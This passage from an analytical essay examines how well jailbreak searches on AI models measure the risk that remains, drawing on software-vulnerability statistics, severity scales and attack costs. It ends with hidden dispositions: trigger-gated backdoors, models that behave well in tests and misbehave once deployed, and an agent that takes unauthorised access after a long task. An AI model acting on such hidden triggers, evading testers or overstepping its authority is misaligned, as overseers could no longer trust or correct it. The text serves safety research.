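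The developers of these methods knew of the limit. Böhme's claims in *STADS* hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that the Good–Turing estimate covers an attacker whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability varies a lot between users, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

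Related work on language models has the same limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to bring out a bad behaviour, then extrapolates to the far larger number of queries a model receives in use. This could work well for accidents with ordinary users, whose questions next month will probably resemble last month's. The paper's stated hope is that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. But jailbreakers deliberately write prompts unlike any the developer has seen.

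These methods have some use, but researchers should state which kind of attacker each result applies to. FAR.AI, for example, says its $14,000 figure describes someone using FAR.AI's own toolkit. Such an attacker is a reasonable stand-in for an amateur who combines published tricks, but a poor one for a skilled team with weeks to work.

A developer could also measure directly how much its search missed. After finishing the search, it could hire a team to play the attacker, using an ordinary account and methods the developer hasn't seen, and keep its safeguards unchanged until the team was done. It would then count how many of the kinds of jailbreak the team found were already on its own list. If the team found 30 kinds and the developer already knew of 24, the developer's search missed an estimated 20% of what this sort of attacker finds. With only 30 finds, the 95% range runs from about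 8% to 39%. The method works however the developer carried out its own search, but the hired team has to resemble the attackers the developer is worried about, and whether it does is a matter of judgment.

### Data that developers would have to publish

Outsiders can't apply most of these methods today, because developers publish totals and leave out the details that the formulas need.

| Method | Data needed |
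|---|---|
| Rule of three | Number of attempts in every search, including those that found nothing, and how the testers chose them |
| Good–Turing | How many times testers found each kind of failure, and the rule for deciding what counts as a kind |
| Capture–recapture | Complete lists from two teams that attacked the same version, and which finds matched |
| Reliability growth | Effort spent before each find, and when each repair took effect |

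For all of them, outsiders would also need to know which version the testers attacked and how much of the system they could see.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) similarly criticizes published catalogues of language model errors for giving the number of error types at the end of a study but not how that number grew with the sample. Anthropic's account of its classifier bounties gives the number of queries and high-risk jailbreaks for each system. Readers can calculate an average rate from these figures, but they can't tell whether the 13 jailbreaks found against the oldest design came steadily or all in the first week. For its search on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the computing time and the best method's success rate, which are not enough for any of the four.

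*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, suggests a better format. It plots the probability that testers have found a jailbreak after each strategy they try, up to a fixed limit. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve for patients' survival, and its advantage is that cases with no jailbreak by the end still count. The area under the curve gives a single score, and if two models both break, the one that lasted longer gets the lower score.

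None of this requires a developer to publish a single prompt, because the kinds of failure could have code numbers.

If outsiders knew when each jailbreak was found, they could also check whether the forecasts work. Littlewood and Strigini report that no single reliability model is accurate for every product, but that engineers can try several on a product's own failure record and learn which to trust. Outsiders could likewise fit each reliability model to the jailbreaks found in the first half of a red-teaming campaign and see how well it predicts the second half. A reliability model that failed this test, in which the same people attack the same system throughout, would be no use for predicting what strangers will find after release.

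## Whether bugs run out: evidence from software security

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing flaws makes software harder to attack. The answer depends largely on how many flaws there are. Suppose an attacker has found one vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone misuse a program), and the program's maker then finds and fixes one too. If the program has ten vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find, there is a 10% chance that the maker has fixed the attacker's. If it has 10,000, the chance is 0.01%, and the attacker can mostly ignore the maker's work. The convergence reading is right only if jailbreaks are closer to the first case. Nobody has long, dated records of jailbreaks, but security researchers have them for software vulnerabilities.

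### Whether reports dry up

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla used a US government index of published vulnerabilities to test whether software runs out of them. If people were using up the flaws in a release, reports of new ones should have become rarer as it aged. He found no statistically significant trend for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. From a larger set of 1,391 vulnerabilities, he also tracked those that had entered software in each year from 1997 to 2000. Reports clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

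When Rescorla pooled all the data, accepting biases that exaggerate the decline, the supply of vulnerabilities seemed to halve about every three years. The supply of severe ones fell slightly more slowly. He concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort people were putting into finding vulnerabilities, and suggested moving some of that effort into recovering from the ones that turn up.

This result doesn't rule out a decline too small to detect. Reports fell with age for three of his four releases, though any one of those trends could easily have been chance.

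Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They dated each vulnerability by checking old versions of the source code, whereas Rescorla had relied on the index's lists of affected versions. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 were already in the code at the start. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A reliability growth model estimated that the expected wait for the next one rose from about 20 days at the start of the study to 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older vulnerabilities, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

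The supply of vulnerabilities did shrink, but slowly. The median life of an old vulnerability was at least 2.6 years, and the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Two of Rescorla's four releases had been out for about three years, so he could hardly have detected a decline this slow in them. The other two had been out for about seven, so short records don't explain the whole difference. OpenBSD's developers may also have searched harder than most.

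Later work mostly supports a slow decline in vulnerabilities in well-maintained projects. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) had predicted a faster decline, but a note on that paper now refers readers to the slower estimate. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no overall trend across a wider range of projects, though individual projects often had strong upward or downward trends.

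Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If half the searchers lose interest, reports may halve even though just as many flaws remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes may largely reflect how many people are working on them.

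A low count of vulnerabilities, on the other hand, may only mean that a project puts little effort into looking. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) draws this conclusion from OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web. After Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, the project became far more active, and by the end of 2016 developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

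### How often two people find the same flaw

If flaws are plentiful and equally easy to find, two searchers should rarely find the same one. On a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's argument because, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that hadn't received enough study.

Thirteen years later, two teams published estimates within months of each other. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still unknown to the public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. CyberScoop gives RAND's rates as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after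 14 years.

The exploits RAND studied lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaws behind them were first discovered. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. RAND's researchers found no characteristic that predicted a long life, and The Intercept (2017) reports that severe vulnerabilities were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used the records of software projects. They took serious vulnerabilities and counted how many a second party had independently reported:

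| Software | Vulnerabilities | Also found by a second party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The gap is widest over short periods. Within three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with less than 1% in RAND's data.

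Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each team studied. RAND's exploits came from a skilled group and resembled what a government might keep for its own operations. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the maker, and some of those were easy to find with common tools. Easier flaws should have more finders, and less serious ones seem to as well. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe tier of reports and 28.1% for the next.

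The teams also compared different searchers. RAND examined whether the public would find bugs that one private group already knew about. Herr and colleagues counted bugs found by any two parties, including Google, through its own automated testing, and an outsider who might be running a similar tool.

The project records can make independent rediscovery look either rarer or more common than it is. Once a fix is public, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, so Herr and colleagues miss later finders, as well as criminals who never report. But when a well-known researcher finds a flaw in some component, others may look there too, and their finds aren't really independent. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

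Rediscoveries of the same bug are hard to count, even in software. Herr and colleagues had to lower their first estimates of the rediscovery rate for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because Google's testing system had filed duplicates of its own reports. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, although two groups found it within days of each other. With only two duplicates among 57 vulnerabilities, OpenSSL's true rediscovery rate could be from about 0.4% to 12%.

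RAND's estimate therefore seems more relevant to a capable attacker who keeps a flaw secret, while the higher estimates are a better guide to what a bounty programme will see. A developer whose bounty hunters keep reporting the same jailbreaks shouldn't assume they would also find one that a skilled criminal is hiding. Neither study shows how many flaws remain, because a few easily found flaws can produce most of the overlap, as can happen in capture–recapture.

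### Old flaws and new searchers

In 2026, AI models began to find flaws that people had missed for decades. Anthropic reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. The flaw was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards. The same model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

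Ozment and Schechter used a model to estimate that about 40 old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD were still undiscovered in 2005. The discovery of another flaw of about that age in 2026 is therefore less surprising than its age suggests, and is consistent with a slowly shrinking supply of bugs.

The FFmpeg find is better evidence that the kind of searcher matters. Automated tests had reached the faulty code millions of times without exposing the error, so more tests of the same kind would probably have kept missing it. A model can search differently, by reading the code and reasoning about it.

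In a 2026 search of open-source projects, OpenAI gave the security company Trail of Bits access to its models. One of the projects was the network program dnsmasq, where OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified flawed code matching four of the six vulnerabilities that a later release fixed. That is a rediscovery rate of 67%, five times the average that Herr and colleagues found. But with only six vulnerabilities, the true rate could be from about 22% to 96%, and companies are more likely to publicise the projects where their tools did well.

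If searchers using strong AI models tend to find the same flaws, defenders can use the best model to find and fix much of what an attacker with a similar model would find later. This would favour convergence, but only if defenders get the model before attackers do and someone has time to make the repairs.

These finds are stronger evidence that a new searcher is powerful than that flaws are plentiful. Showing that flaws are plentiful would require running the same model repeatedly on the same unchanged program and checking whether it kept finding new flaws at the same rate. The finds do show that a slowdown under one method can't establish that few flaws are left. Rescorla allowed for this in 2004 by limiting his argument to new examples of known kinds of vulnerability. He thought that research into new kinds, or into automatic discovery, might well be worthwhile.

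### How far the comparison carries over to jailbreaks

A software vulnerability usually sits in particular lines of code. Once a developer corrects them, it normally stays fixed, although about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects are incomplete. A jailbreak instead depends on how the whole model responds to certain inputs. There are no clear boundaries between these inputs, so it is often unclear whether two prompts exploit one weakness or two. Retraining against one jailbreak can also block others that nobody has found, or weaken refusals elsewhere. An estimate that 40 vulnerabilities remain in OpenBSD therefore has a clearer meaning than an estimate that 40 jailbreaks remain in a chatbot would.

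Some parts of the system around a model behave differently. One of Anthropic's bounty hunters was helped by an ordinary software flaw, which Anthropic could find and correct like any other. The comparison with software works best for flaws of this kind.

How quickly software is replaced matters even more. OpenBSD's decline took six years to become statistically clear, in a program where at least 61% of the lines at the end of the study were unchanged from the beginning. No leading AI model stays in place long enough to show such a slow decline, and a new model is closer to a rewritten program than to an updated one.

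If jailbreaks are running out, progress has to carry over from one release to the next through what the developer keeps: its training methods, classifiers, monitoring and collection of past attacks. That isn't guaranteed, since newer code in OpenBSD and Firefox wasn't necessarily more secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker jailbreak resistance.

The warning from OpenSSL about low counts carries over almost unchanged to companies that accept no jailbreak reports.

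Rescorla's doubts about disclosure carry over much less well, at least for models that run on the developer's own servers. In his calculation, reporting a flaw reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. C_private is the harm done while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public is the harm after the announcement, when many more attackers use it against people who haven't installed the fix. With p at 12.7%, the average rate from Herr and colleagues, the private harm would have to be about seven times the public harm. With RAND's 5.7%, it would have to be more than 16 times. Rescorla thought the private harm was unlikely to exceed the public harm even slightly, because people installed fixes so slowly.

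A developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, without telling anyone how the jailbreak worked. C_public is then close to zero, and fixing the jailbreak is worthwhile even if another attacker would probably never have found it, as long as the fix doesn't block too many honest users. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes when a maker can fix a flaw without disclosing it. The case for fixing jailbreaks in hosted models therefore doesn't depend on their running out.

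For a model that people download, his argument keeps most of its force, because the developer can't make anyone install a safer version.

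## Which jailbreaks count as failures that matter

The convergence reading can be right even if jailbreaks never run out, because search only has to find the ones that matter. But its supporters can then dismiss any late find by saying that it didn't matter, so nobody can test the claim until "matter" has a fixed meaning. A reasonable one is expected harm:

expected harm = chance that an attacker uses the jailbreak before the developer fixes it × extra harm it lets the attacker do

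A jailbreak matters only if it gives the attacker harmful help they couldn't get from a textbook or another model. Testers check whether a jailbreak reaches a set threshold rather than measuring expected harm directly, and these thresholds vary considerably.

### One jailbreak, several verdicts

Suppose that a jailbreak works on a random 80% of harmful requests. Its answers contain 60% of the details on any tester's list, and they are correct half the time, whereas a model without safeguards would be correct three-quarters of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

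| Tester | Requests it must work on | Standard for the answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | All 10 | Half the score of an unguarded model | Fails, with 8 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All 8, or more than 5 to count as "high-risk" | The same | High-risk, with 6, but not universal |
| Timm and colleagues | Three-quarters of the 72 in a domain | Helpful, relevant, and with half the harmful details on a list | Universal, with about 58 |
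| UK AISI | A range, with no published number | Accuracy close to that of a similar unguarded model | Probably fails |
| OpenAI (private red teams) | Several, then long hacking tasks | Breaks OpenAI's policy, then performs well on the tasks | Passes the first check, probably fails the second |

So one tester could report a universal jailbreak and another could report none, and both would be describing the same method accurately.

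Requiring answers to all ten questions is a strict standard. A jailbreak that works on 80% of requests would meet it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). To have an even chance, a jailbreak would have to work on about 93% of requests, well above FAR.AI's 75%.

The standards also differ in how much detail an answer must contain. Anthropic's teams required an answer to score at least half as high as their own unguarded model, while Timm and colleagues required at least half of the listed details. If an unguarded model covers 80% of a list, an answer that covers 45% passes Anthropic's test but fails FAR.AI's. Timm and colleagues also built their lists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model. A stronger model may give dangerous details that DeepSeek's answers lacked, and those would earn no credit.

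UK AISI's standard is the closest to measuring harm, because an attacker needs correct answers. But the chart comparing its ten-minute and seven-hour searches shows only whether the systems complied. UK AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

A jailbreak could also fail all five tests and still matter a great deal. One that works on only a single request may be all a skilled attacker needs, if that request covers the step where they are stuck.

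### Grading severity

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak can do, which can differ a thousandfold between two jailbreaks. The harm depends on how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how good the model's help is, how much skill the attacker needs, how likely the attacker is to get caught, and whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long task.

The chance of getting caught is easy to overlook. Suppose an attacker needs 50 good answers and can choose between two methods. A loud one works 90% of the time, but each try carries a 5% risk of a ban. A quiet one works 60% of the time, with a 0.5% risk. The loud method takes about 56 tries, and the chance of getting through them without a ban is

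0.95^56 ≈ 6%

The quiet method takes about 83 tries, but the attacker avoids a ban 66% of the time. It is far more dangerous than the loud method, though only the loud method would pass FAR.AI's test.

The most detailed public proposal for grading severity is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 and is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things and add up the scores:

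- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack that the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
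- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open one, but they can't lower it.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point stands for a fixed multiple of risk, because expected harm is a product and adding such points multiplies the risks. The scale's main gap is that none of the four scores covers the chance of getting caught, so the loud and quiet methods could get the same grade. It also has no separate score for whether a jailbreak lasts through a long task, though breadth and ease of weaponization partly cover that.

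Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, and no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is CJS-0 because every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak can stop mattering even if nobody fixes it.

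This seems right, but the tools an attacker already has include other companies' models, so a developer whose safeguards fail can point out that a rival's model would have given the same help. Anthropic, which sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones, made this kind of comparison about the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension and called it minor. A few days earlier, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had written that the jailbreak's exact severity "remains contested". The comparison is relevant to how much harm the jailbreak could do, but if every developer relied on it, none would have much reason to fix a weakness they all shared.

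In their AI Frontiers article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to help extend it beyond cybersecurity. A shared scale would at least make disagreements between developers easier to settle.

### Harm that takes many steps

OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes many exchanges with the model. It argues more tentatively that the same is true in biology. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their project, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down considerably.

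OpenAI's own tests give this argument some support. Its best automated jailbreak solved 83% of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, but only 10% against an early version of the safeguards. If a typical task took 200 interactions, and any block ended the attempt, the safeguards needed to stop only about 1% of interactions to cause this drop:

0.83 × 0.99^200 ≈ 0.11

So a safeguard that nearly always misses a jailbroken step can still stop most long tasks.

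The biology results support the same conclusion. OpenAI had red-teamers attempt six tasks that stand in for work on novel biological threats, and in early testing the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. If each prompt has a 6.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who needs ten answers will make about 154 attempts on average, and the safeguards will catch about 144 of them. A reasonably attentive developer would ban such an account.

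But most steps in an attack may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI lets everyone use its models for debugging and much other work that attackers also need. Suppose the safeguards block only three of an operation's fifty steps, and a fresh jailbreak works nine times in ten. Even if any failure ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds 73% of the time (0.9^3), compared with about 0.5% in the earlier example, where every step needed a jailbreak.

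The argument also wrongly assumes that a narrow jailbreak works for only a few exchanges. Searching a large program for flaws could take hundreds of similar exchanges, and a narrow jailbreak that unlocked only this task could work for the whole search.

Skilled attackers need less help from a model. OpenAI says existing groups can't carry out the worst cyberattacks because they lack some mix of skills, staff, hardware and money. A group that lacks only one skill might need only one narrow jailbreak. In biology, OpenAI is concerned about experts as well as novices. Attackers can also take each question to whichever model will answer it, so no single developer sees the whole project.

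The argument therefore works well for a novice who needs help with nearly everything, but much less well for a capable group that lacks only one thing. It gives no reason to worry less about the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, some of which kept working through long tasks.

### What a price deters

A jailbreak's cost affects the other part of expected harm, the chance that an attacker finds and uses it. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit costs an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000, though the true cost could be far higher. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone costs $24 on Grok.

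These prices are roughly the cost of trying one attack multiplied by the number of attacks it takes to find one that works. About one in 16 random attacks was universal on Grok, which implies a cost of about $3.70 per try. On Gemini, one in 56 was universal, which implies about $5 per try. At those costs per try, the attacks that FAR.AI's expert chose would have cost about $5 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The real costs would be somewhat higher because attacks that work go through more rounds of testing.

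The Cognitive Revolution describes the $300 ceiling for the two weaker models as API credits, which pay for use of the model. The ceiling therefore excludes the labour of building a toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts. However, FAR.AI tested successful attacks on all 72 requests in a domain, while an attacker needs answers only to their own requests.

That difference also affects which methods an attacker can afford. Adaptive attacks were too expensive for FAR.AI's large test, but Timm and colleagues say such attacks are affordable for a handful of prompts, which may be all a real attacker wants.

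For the strongest models, $14,000 probably overstates what a skilled person would have to spend. UK AISI often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6, although its testers could see much more of the safeguards than an attacker can. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000. But Gleave has said his team needs weeks for the best-defended models, and three weeks of one person's time would cost $24,000.

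A price of $58 wouldn't deter anyone planning a serious attack. A price of $14,000 might stop someone acting alone on an impulse, but it wouldn't stop a state, or a criminal gang that expects to make more than that from one victim. The skill required would probably stop more people than the money would.

The price of jailbreaking one model also matters less if an attacker can use another instead. An attacker who needs only the help that Grok 4.5 can give will pay $58 to jailbreak it, however well Anthropic and OpenAI defend their models. Strong safeguards on the best models therefore mainly restrict access to abilities that weaker models don't have.

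Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost per user further. If one person spends $14,000 finding one and 1,000 others copy it, the average cost is about $14 each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Anthropic's warning that someone with no legitimate way to get paid for a jailbreak might sell it on a black market, where a few buyers could cover the cost of finding it. But wide sharing also makes the developer more likely to notice and block the jailbreak, so the low cost may not last.

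Automation can also reduce the effort needed to find the next jailbreak. Once someone has built a program that finds jailbreaks in well-defended models, running it again takes mostly computing time. An estimate of that effort based on this year's tools may therefore be much too high next year.

### The adaptation buffer

UK AISI argues that safeguards are worth having even if they can't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some won't defend it well. But strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay cheap, widespread misuse. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It gives people time to put the same ability to good use, governments time to strengthen their rules, and society time to become more resilient.

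Suppose a new model can find software flaws that no earlier model could. If attackers can't easily get that help from it, software companies can use the model to repair their products first. OpenAI makes a similar argument for giving defenders access to GPT-5.6, which it says is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It also warns that this opportunity may narrow.

The buffer lasts until a poorly defended model catches up. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. People can easily remove a downloaded model's refusals, so the buffer could last roughly that long at most. It ends sooner if another leading company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The buffer may already be over for any dangerous ability that Grok 4.5 has.

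Even half a year could be enough to fix a lot of software. It would probably help much less in biology, where better defences may involve new vaccines, equipment and laws. UK AISI claims only that safeguards can create this buffer, and the buffer's value depends on whether anyone uses the time to improve defences.

On this argument, a jailbreak matters most if it gives many people easy access to a new ability before defenders have adapted. One that a single expert finds and keeps private would hardly shorten the time they have to adapt, but it could still be dangerous if the expert works for a group that needs to use it only once.

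### Are hard-to-find jailbreaks less harmful?

The convergence reading assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that the failures left after a long search are no more harmful than the ones people found. If they are much more harmful, a developer can find nearly all the failures and still leave most of the danger in place.

Suppose that a system has 100 failures, and that the developer finds and fixes 95 of them. The five it misses are much harder for attackers to find, but they give far more dangerous help:

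| | 95 found and fixed | 5 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker would use each one within a year, if nobody fixed it | 50% | 2% |
| Harm if an attacker used it | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Expected harm from each | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm from all | $95 million | $500 million |

The developer has fixed 95% of the failures but removed only 16% of the expected harm.

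The result depends almost entirely on how harmful the missed failures are. If each of the five would cause $2 million of harm, like the others, they would account for about 0.2% of the expected harm, and the search would have been very successful. For half the expected harm to remain, each missed failure would have to cause $950 million of harm, 475 times as much as one of the others. That ratio is large, but not absurd when comparing help with a pathogen to help with a minor hack.

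There is some evidence that hard-to-find jailbreaks are less harmful. Getting past strong safeguards often requires disguising a request elaborately, which can make the model's answers worse, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore still get answers that don't help.

Other results suggest the opposite. UK AISI's seven-hour jailbreak performed about as well as its ten-minute one. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak took an enormous amount of computing to find but barely reduced the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect that attackers can develop methods that preserve more of a model's ability.

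Developers also work hardest to block the requests they consider most dangerous. UK AISI usually finds jailbreaks much more easily outside biology than within it. If biology jailbreaks are both harder to find and more harmful than typical jailbreaks in other domains, then across the whole system, the harder-to-find failures will tend to be the more harmful ones. These priorities are good, but because of them, a fall in the number of jailbreaks found may be a poor measure of the remaining danger.

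Who finds a jailbreak also matters. The attackers most able to find a difficult one include states and well-funded criminals, who can also do more with it than an amateur could. The CJS scale gives a lower score to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find. That's reasonable if the difficulty mainly reduces the number of attackers who will have it, but the score could be too low if those few are the most dangerous.

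A developer that wants to reduce expected harm should therefore look beyond the failures that are easiest to find. It could ask specialists which few answers would help an attacker most and have its best red-teamers spend most of their time trying to get those answers. It would probably find fewer jailbreaks this way, but in the example, finding and fixing just one of the five missed failures would remove more expected harm than fixing the other 95.

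## How a user-induced jailbreak differs from a hidden disposition

Every failure discussed so far starts with a person trying to get harmful help. Some researchers worry more about a model that would act against its developer's intent without being asked, in circumstances no tester tried. If testers keep missing jailbreaks, they may also miss such a tendency, depending on how similar the two searches are.

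### What a disposition is

A disposition is what something would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if it spends fifty years in a cupboard. For a model, take some behaviour B that its developer doesn't intend, such as sabotaging an operator's work, and some conditions C. The model has a hidden disposition to do B if

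P(B | C) is substantial, while P(B | ordinary testing) ≈ 0

How large "substantial" has to be depends on the behaviour. For sabotage, one time in a thousand would be plenty.

A claim about a disposition means little unless it includes the conditions in which the behavior appears. A hydraulic press breaks almost anything, so breaking in one doesn't show that an object is fragile. Similarly, almost any model will write a threat if a user dictates it word for word, so writing one in that case doesn't show that the model is disposed to make threats.

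A disposition can also be present while something keeps it from showing. A glass packed in foam survives a fall and is still fragile. Similarly, in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, the classifiers hid how rarely the model itself refused.

### Three models

An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a toxin until a user disguises the request fits the definition of a hidden disposition, with the disguised request as C. The jailbreak is the input, and its success reveals a disposition to comply with requests written in that way.

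The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a stranger case, which Evan Hubinger develops in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In it, a model behaves perfectly until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then acts against its operators. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes and published as a challenge. Nobody knew the factors when Hubinger wrote, though he thought someone would probably publish them eventually. The model has this disposition from the day it is trained, even if the factors don't appear for decades.

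Finally, an agent might spend ten hours failing to repair a program, then use a password it came across to enter a system without permission, even though nobody told it to. It may never have behaved this way in a shorter task. Hubinger discusses a related problem called suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because of a defect or gap in its reasoning, and would stop behaving well if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation.

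All three models have hidden dispositions in the literal sense. But people who worry about hidden dispositions usually mean tendencies that appear without persuasion from a user, and the term has that narrower meaning from here on.

| | Assistant that yields to a disguised request | Model that waits for the RSA-2048 primes | Agent that oversteps after long failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the trigger? | A user who wants the help | Whoever publishes the primes | The task itself |
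| Does the tester know what success looks like? | Yes | Only vaguely | Yes, if the limits of its authority are clear |
| Can testers produce the trigger? | Usually, with enough search | No | Yes, but each trial is long |
| Does the model work against the search? | It refuses, but in the same way in tests and in use | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Does the behaviour reveal a goal? | No, mainly compliance | Yes, by assumption | Unclear |

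The source of the trigger determines which safeguards can help. A developer can ban someone who keeps sending disguised requests. But when an agent acts on a hidden disposition, its customer has done nothing wrong, so banning the account would be pointless and the developer would have to monitor what the agent does.

Jailbreak testers have a list of forbidden requests and a fairly clear idea of what a forbidden answer looks like. Even so, FAR.AI's graders missed many successful jailbreaks. Someone testing the RSA model wouldn't know whether to look for theft, sabotage or a subtly wrong answer.

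The RSA trigger works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes one step, but someone who has only 8,051 and tries each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find a factor. If the product has 617 digits, a computer can still multiply the factors easily but can't feasibly search for them. A model could use any condition with this property as its trigger, even one that nobody knows how to satisfy. In that case, a tester who had read the model's code perfectly still couldn't prove that the trigger exists.

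Most triggers would probably be more ordinary. Hubinger mentions the date, since a model trained on web text could learn roughly when its training ended. Testers can type in a false date, though they may find it harder to make everything else in the conversation match. For the agent, the main obstacle is running time. If it misbehaves only after ten hours, 1,000 trials take 10,000 hours, and one-hour tests will find nothing, however many are run.

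A model that could recognise tests would make the search even harder. *Latent Adversarial Training*, a later proposal that builds on Hubinger's, describes the basic worry that a model may behave well in training because it recognises training, then behave badly once it notices that its situation differs from training. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models recognise tests.

If a model can't tell testing from use, it has much less room to hide. In a simple model of Hubinger's, it can only misbehave at random and hope to do so after release. Suppose the chance is q at every step, testing lasts n steps and use lasts m steps. The chance that the model gets through testing and then misbehaves is

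(1 − q)^n × (1 − (1 − q)^m)

When testing and use are equally long, the best choice of q gives only ½ × ½ = 25%. When testing is 100 times as long, the best choice gives about 0.4%. The danger therefore comes mostly from differences between testing and use. One such difference is length, since a large deployment would normally last far longer than the tests.

Inferring a goal from behaviour is hardest in the agent's case. The agent might have taken the extra access to serve an aim of its own, or it might have pursued the assigned task too hard. Testers could offer it access that would be useless for the task. If it never takes that access, overzealousness is the likelier explanation, and the developer could reasonably try clearer limits before anything more drastic.

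### A backdoor that testing can't find

The RSA model is only a thought experiment, but cryptographers have proved that something similar is possible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few minor details.

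The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The model checks part of every input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever output the key holder has chosen. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the same model without the backdoor. A tester who doesn't have the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.

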